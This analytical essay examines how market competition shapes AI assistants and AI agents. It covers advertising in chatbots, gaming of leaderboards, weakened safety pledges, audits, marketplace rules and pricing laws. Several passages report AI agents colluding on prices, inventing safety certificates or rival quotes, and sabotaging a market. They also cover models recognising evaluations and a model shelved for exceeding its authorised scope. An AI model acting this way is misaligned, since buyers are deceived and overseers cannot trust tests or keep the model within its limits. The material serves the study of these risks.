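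Even if advertisers had no influence over ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would still have a conflict of interest. Suppose ChatGPT could settle a question in two messages or spread the answer over six. The longer version offers up to three times as many places for an advertisement. To avoid favouring longer answers for this reason, OpenAI would also have to keep advertising revenue from affecting how it trains and evaluates the assistant. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice-president, told an industry audience that the company would protect users' trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday is sceptical, noting that Facebook made privacy promises to an American regulator in 2011 and later faced a $5 billion penalty.

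Microsoft has placed advertisements in its assistant since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat, and Google began adding them to the AI-written summaries in its search engine in 2024. Anthropic announced in February 2026, in *Claude is a space to think*, that Claude would stay free of advertising. It argued that advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations or steer them towards a purchase, when the most useful answer might be a short one. Refusing advertising probably costs Anthropic less revenue than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic depends more on businesses and subscribers.

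Competition lets people who dislike advertising switch to another assistant, and it gave Anthropic a reason to publicise its refusal to run advertisements. A monopolist could also run a free assistant with advertisements, and in Anderson and Coate's broadcasting model, a single owner shows more of them than two rivals do. The spread of advertising in assistants is therefore weak evidence of harm from competition. Better evidence would be a developer weakening the separation between answers and advertisements after losing users or advertisers to a rival, but OpenAI's description contains no example of this.

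The separation matters because people are bad at spotting advertisements inside an answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot whose replies contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled ones. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones more highly, but found the practice manipulative and intrusive once they learned about it. As with flattery, users gave higher ratings to replies they would have objected to if they had understood them. The result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, which shows its advertisements separately, but it suggests that a less scrupulous rival could hide advertisements in its answers without losing many users, at least at first.

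### Competing for a public ranking

Developers also compete for places on public leaderboards, which they can use to attract customers and investors. On Chatbot Arena, the best known in 2025, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and models are ranked by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argues that Chatbot Arena's rules favoured a few large developers, who could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

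Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together received about 30 percent. In their tests, training on Arena data improved a model's performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112 percent, with much less sign of improvement elsewhere.

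LMArena, which operated the leaderboard, disputed several of these figures. It replied that every developer could test models before release, and that it published scores only for models that developers then made public. New votes after a release gradually correct a lucky score, but they don't correct for a version that wins votes because it is chattier or more flattering. Since 2024, LMArena had offered a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, which deals with part of this problem.

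In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 ranked near the top of LMArena's leaderboard. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it differed from the model that people could download, which later ranked far lower. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. It also published some of the votes for inspection and tightened its own policies.

The role of competition is easier to see here than with flattery or companions. A rank matters only relative to rivals, so a single provider would have no reason to test 27 versions to gain a few places. A monopolist might still train on users' votes to make its assistant more popular. Competition adds effort spent on looking better than rivals, which is partly business stealing, and makes rankings a less reliable guide for anyone choosing a model.

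### Promises to hold back

Competition can also affect whether developers keep their safety promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A monopolist would have no use for such a condition, so this is unusually direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a burdensome safety commitment. By contrast, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back this model may have hurt OpenAI less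 than a general pause in development would have, because the company already had a strong model on sale and an agent that exceeds its authority could harm paying customers.

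## Can training, rules and market design make constraints hold under competition?

A seller who is honest only when honesty pays will compare what a lie earns with what it might cost. If a lie earns g, the chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is F (including the return of any gain), honesty pays when

p × F > g.

Suppose a false safety certificate earns a charger firm an extra 200 a month, and inspectors check one firm in twenty each month. The penalty then has to exceed 4,000 to make the false certificate unprofitable on average. If a court could collect only 1,000 from the firm, inspectors would have to check more than one firm in five.

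The inspection rate needed to deter violations varies widely across actual penalties. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, mention that a driver who evades a toll in Virginia owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, catching just under 5 percent of evaders is enough to remove the gain from evading a $5 toll. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so catching between 10 and 20 percent of them would remove the gain even from a sale that was pure profit.

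A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of following it. Suppose two sellers share a monthly profit of 100. If both are honest, or both lie, each earns 50. If only one lies, it earns 65 and the other earns 35. Each gains 15 by lying, whatever the other does. An expected penalty of 20 makes lying unprofitable for both, and they still earn 50 each. If the rule covers only one of them, perhaps because the other sells from abroad, the covered seller stays honest and earns 35 while the other lies and earns 65.

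A voluntary pledge doesn't change these payoffs, so each seller still gains by breaking it unless buyers reward the sellers who keep it. In some of the price wars that Karten and colleagues simulated, mass bankruptcy still occurred when most firms refused to cut prices, but not when all of them did. Refusing to cut prices harms buyers, however, so a common rule can also sustain harmful conduct.

### Audits

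Das and colleagues study how to choose whom to audit when people adjust their claims to the audit policy. They focus on benefit and loan applications, but their numerical example also fits a marketplace. Half of the sellers have ordinary goods, which earn 1, and half have premium goods, which earn 2. The fine for falsely claiming to be premium is 4. If the chance of an audit is p, an ordinary seller earns 1 by telling the truth and an average of 2 − 4p by lying, so every ordinary seller lies until p reaches one in four. As p crosses that threshold, the auditor's own payoff jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.88, so an audit programme that is slightly too small can be nearly worthless.

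A fixed audit budget can also fail when many sellers lie at once, because each claim is then less likely to be audited. Suppose a marketplace has 100 sellers, 50 of whom honestly claim to be premium, and can afford 20 audits. Each claim has a 40 percent chance of being audited, which is enough to keep the market honest. But if all 100 sellers claim to be premium, the chance falls to 20 percent and lying becomes profitable. AI agents could make such a shift more likely, since they can quickly copy a successful false claim. A budget of more than 25 audits would make lying unprofitable however many sellers did it. The marketplace would normally carry out only about 13 of those audits and hold the rest in reserve in case claims rose.

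In this model, doubling the fine halves the number of audits needed, and higher fines never do harm. That depends on audits that make no mistakes. If an audit catches a fraction d of false claims and wrongly flags a fraction f of true ones, the condition for honesty becomes

p(d − f)F > g.

Suppose a quarter of sellers are audited, and an audit flags 90% of those who lie (d = 0.9) and 10% of those who are honest (f = 0.1). To deter lying, the fine has to be more than five times the gain from it. Honest sellers then lose, on average, at least an eighth of that gain to wrongful fines.

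### Testing models as sellers

Audits of firms find lies after buyers have read them. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) proposes testing models before release in simulated markets and bargaining games. An evaluator would vary the payoff of each choice and record how the model's behavior changes. A certificate would cover one version of the model with a specific prompt, set of tools and task, and would lapse if any of these changed. Developers whose models passed would get some protection in negligence cases, and insurers could demand certificates from firms that use AI for high-impact work.

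Chen, Hansen, Lu and a colleague trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a few hundred examples each. They trained one to maximise its own payoff, and the other, the "moral" version, to also give weight to how good an action would be if everyone took it. They then had copies of each model, including the original GPT-4o, set prices against each other under a prompt that told them not to undermine profits. The original model's prices rose to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, and the self-interested version's prices settled at the monopoly level. The moral version resisted stable collusion, and its prices moved towards the competitive level when the prompt encouraged exploration.

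The original model was unselfish. In the bargaining games, its choices showed an aversion to coming out ahead of its partner that was almost three times as strong as people's. In a market, the partner is a rival seller, and generosity towards a rival harms buyers. A model that colludes could therefore pass a test that rewards cooperation in general.

The main weakness of testing is that a model may recognise the test. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the payoffs and settings so widely that a developer can't prepare for them, and treating deliberate test detection the way the law treats devices that cheat emissions tests. The test also has to resemble the job, since models that describe products accurately may still cheat when they negotiate. A model that fails still has to be fixed, and the training penalties tried so far have reduced fabrication without eliminating it.

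### Trades that agents cannot break

A marketplace can also change what agents are able to do. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared eight sets of rules for 18 agents that ran on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 a unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. The agents bartered, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods without delivering its own. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own gains and told them they had no obligation to cooperate. From round 51 of 200, the researchers also added programs that always cheated, reaching 16 by the end.

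| Rules | How they work | Average total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both agents agree, a neutral program carries out the swap | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop cheats and seek reputable partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program warns, fines and suspends frequent cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents can only warn each other | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Agents can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
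| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 to complain, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation did best because it prevents cheating instead of punishing it. It was free, and agents used it for 58 percent of their trades. Contracts were cumbersome. Agents rejected or ignored many of them and breached 21 percent of those that came due. They made 2,717 trades with contracts available, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. Victims who went to court gained 2 if they won and lost 3 if they didn't, so a complaint was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 60 percent.

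Ng and Shen attribute the two worst results mainly to agents' reluctance to pay to punish cheats. This can't fully explain them, because a court that nobody used would leave agents about as well off as with messages alone. Chance may also have played a part, since the researchers ran each set of rules only once. When they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage the market, honest agents' gains rose by 14 percent in the first attempt. That increase is about as large as mediation's 15 percent lead over choice of partners.

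After six attempts, the most damaging saboteurs reduced honest agents' gains under mediation by about 13 percent. They cited real trades and added claims about a partner's motives that no record could disprove. This kind of mediator also guarantees only delivery, not quality. Every unit of a good in the game was identical, but a mediator that exchanges a buyer's money for a phone charger can't tell whether the charger's safety certificate is real.

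### Verified rankings and costly identities

Where quality varies, a marketplace could test products and rank them by the results instead of by sellers' descriptions. *Toolflation* measured what ten Amazon tools could do in only 300 runs, which a marketplace could easily repeat. Bansal and colleagues found that AI agents acting as buyers usually accept the first proposal they receive. If agents treat search results the same way, ranking by tested quality would turn this bias to buyers' advantage.

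Testing works less well for rare faults. If one charger in 10,000 overheats, a laboratory would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen. Sellers can also submit better samples than they ship, or design the product around the test, as developers have done with chatbot leaderboards.

Rankings and reviews are much less effective if a seller can start again under a new name, as the deceiver did in Karten and colleagues' used-car market. A marketplace could require a deposit for each identity instead of distrusting every newcomer. If a false identity earns 500 before the marketplace closes it, losing a deposit of 600 makes the fraud unprofitable. An honest seller eventually gets the deposit back, so at 10 percent interest the deposit costs her only 60 a year. But someone without 600 to spare can't open a shop, and a marketplace that keeps the deposits of sellers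 it expels has a reason to expel too many.

### Liability for false claims

An AI agent has no money of its own, so a penalty has to fall on a person or firm. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone. A firm is therefore in much the same position whether its seller agent or its copywriter invents a safety certificate. The penalty may be small, because the FTC usually can't fine a firm for a first deception unless the deception also breaks a more specific rule. State authorities and customers can bring their own cases.

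The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also makes traders responsible for misleading claims regardless of intent. It always counts displaying a quality mark without authorisation as unfair. Under either law, the obvious defendant is the firm that sells the goods. The liability of a developer that only supplied the model is less settled.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) provides some evidence that liability can support trade between AI agents when the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as in car repair. The paper simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 agents, with four experts competing for four customers. Each customer had either a big or a small problem and had to accept whatever treatment her expert recommended. When the agents dealt with each other only once, most of these markets broke down, except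 where experts were liable for solving the problem. Liability would not stop an expert from selling an expensive treatment for a small problem. The simulation also enforced liability automatically, whereas a real customer has to discover the failure and win a claim.

Consumer law offers little protection to a supplier who gives a discount because an agent invented a rival quote. The supplier could sue for fraud, but fraud usually requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If the buying firm told its agent only to get a good price, it is unclear whose knowledge would count.

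### Pricing laws and agents told only to win

American states have recently passed several laws on pricing algorithms. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes those in California, Connecticut and Maryland, and the same publication's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* covers two more. New York City's council passed another in November 2026. The laws that ban pricing based on personal data have exceptions, for example for loyalty schemes.

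| Place | What the law restricts | Agreement needed? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data | Yes, or coercion | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Software that uses rivals' private data to advise on rents | No | January 2026 |
| Maryland | Using personal data to raise a shopper's food prices | No | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail and delivery prices based on personal data | No | July 2027 |
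| New Jersey | Software that coordinates rents between landlords | No, it also covers tacit coordination | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Prices of groceries and other goods based on personal data | No | August 2027 |
| New York City | Prices based on personal data | No | One year after signing |

California's law would probably miss two pricing agents that independently learn not to undercut each other. Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm counts as "common" only if it has two or more users and draws on competitors' data. Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* notes that a violation also requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may forbid little that was previously legal. It does make lawsuits easier to start, because under *AB 325* a complaint no longer has to include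 facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New Jersey's rent law goes further by covering systems that advise several landlords through the same or a similar algorithm in a way that helps their prices move in parallel. It might therefore apply to landlords whose agents all run on one model, although no court can test this until the law takes effect. A bill in Congress, described in Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*, would presume an agreement when companies share sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. The bill would not cover agents that watch only public prices.

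Searching prompts for an instruction to collude may not help either. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Gemini agents decide how much of two products to make. Agents prompted to make efficient decisions each took over one product within two rounds, while agents prompted to dominate the market had only partly specialised after five. Neither prompt mentioned coordination. The experiment was small, and Jain and Kiran don't report whether the split raised prices. They want firms to disclose their agents' prompts and test different wordings before use. A law against high prices themselves would not require proof of an agreement, but it could also punish a hotel that charges more because it is nearly full.

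The bans on personal-data pricing more easily cover agents told only to win because, as Mondaq's *The Price Isn't Right* points out, a firm can break them without exchanging anything with a competitor. An agent told to maximise profit might use a customer's location or browsing history to set prices without being asked, if it can see that data, so the safest course for a firm is to withhold it from the agent.

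Whether these bans deter firms depends on how they punish violations. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), the city can fine firms up to $1,000 per violation and count each affected customer separately. If personalised pricing adds $2 to a sale, $1,000 fines would outweigh the gain as long as the city penalised more than one sale in 500. Maryland must give a firm 45 days to correct a violation and cannot take enforcement action if the firm does so in time. A firm could therefore use the banned prices until it received a notice, then stop and keep what it had earned.

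Regulators also know little about how common the practice is. Public evidence is limited, and in October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data in pricing (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

### Who should set an agent's constraints

One view is that developers should build honesty towards third parties into the model, so that no client can switch it off. The firm that deploys an agent profits from its lies, and the people it deceives have no say in its instructions. Where competing sellers use the same model, this also puts them under the same rule without new legislation.

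On the opposing view, the deploying firm and the law should set these limits. The firm, unlike the developer, knows whether its charger has a certificate. What counts as dishonest also depends on the setting. A seller who says she can't go below 50, when she would accept 40, is bluffing in a way most negotiators expect. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers don't ordinarily treat such remarks as statements of material fact. A developer that banned all bluffing would weaken every client's bargaining position. It would also be deciding for whole markets without being accountable to the people in them. Chen and colleagues ask whose judgments shape a model's training, and suggest that a board set up by regulators could choose different standards for different jobs.

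How well a developer's restraint protects buyers depends largely on how easily sellers can switch models. Suppose a seller could earn 100 more a month with a permissive model that lies, while an honest model is worth 60 more a month in other ways. The seller will choose the permissive model, and the honest developer's restraint will protect nobody. An expected fine of 50 a month would reduce the gain from lying to 50, so the seller would keep the honest model. The fine alone would not deter lying, which would still be profitable, so buyers in this case need both the law and the developer's restraint.

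As a compromise, developers could stop models from making claims that contradict the information they have, and let the firm decide on bluffing and tone. Models could still make claims they had never checked, which seem to explain much of the inaccuracy in *Toolflation*. Only the firm can check many of these claims, so it would need to remain liable for them.

### What strict rules cost

Strict rules are hardest on new sellers. If certification costs 5,000, a firm that sells a million chargers pays half a cent for each, while one that sells a thousand pays 5. A newcomer that could otherwise have undercut the market leader by 2 no longer could, and buyers would lose that saving.

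Rules against false claims can also discourage true ones. Suppose a seller could earn an extra 10 a month by truthfully saying that its charger stays cooler than others. If each month there is a 2 percent chance that an auditor wrongly rejects the claim and fines the seller 1,000, the expected fine is 20 a month. The seller therefore leaves the claim out, and buyers don't learn from it that the charger stays cooler.

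Similar concerns helped defeat a New York bill that would have made every generative AI service warn users that its output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She called it "one-size-fits-all" and said it might violate free-speech protections by covering artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill. A warning on every answer would also have done little to help users tell true answers from false ones.

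Bans on personalised prices can remove discounts as well as surcharges. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes that under New York City's law, a shop that combines purchase records with browsing data to decide who gets a coupon loses its exemption, even if the customer pays less. If the shop stops offering the coupon, customers who can't afford the full price may go without the product.
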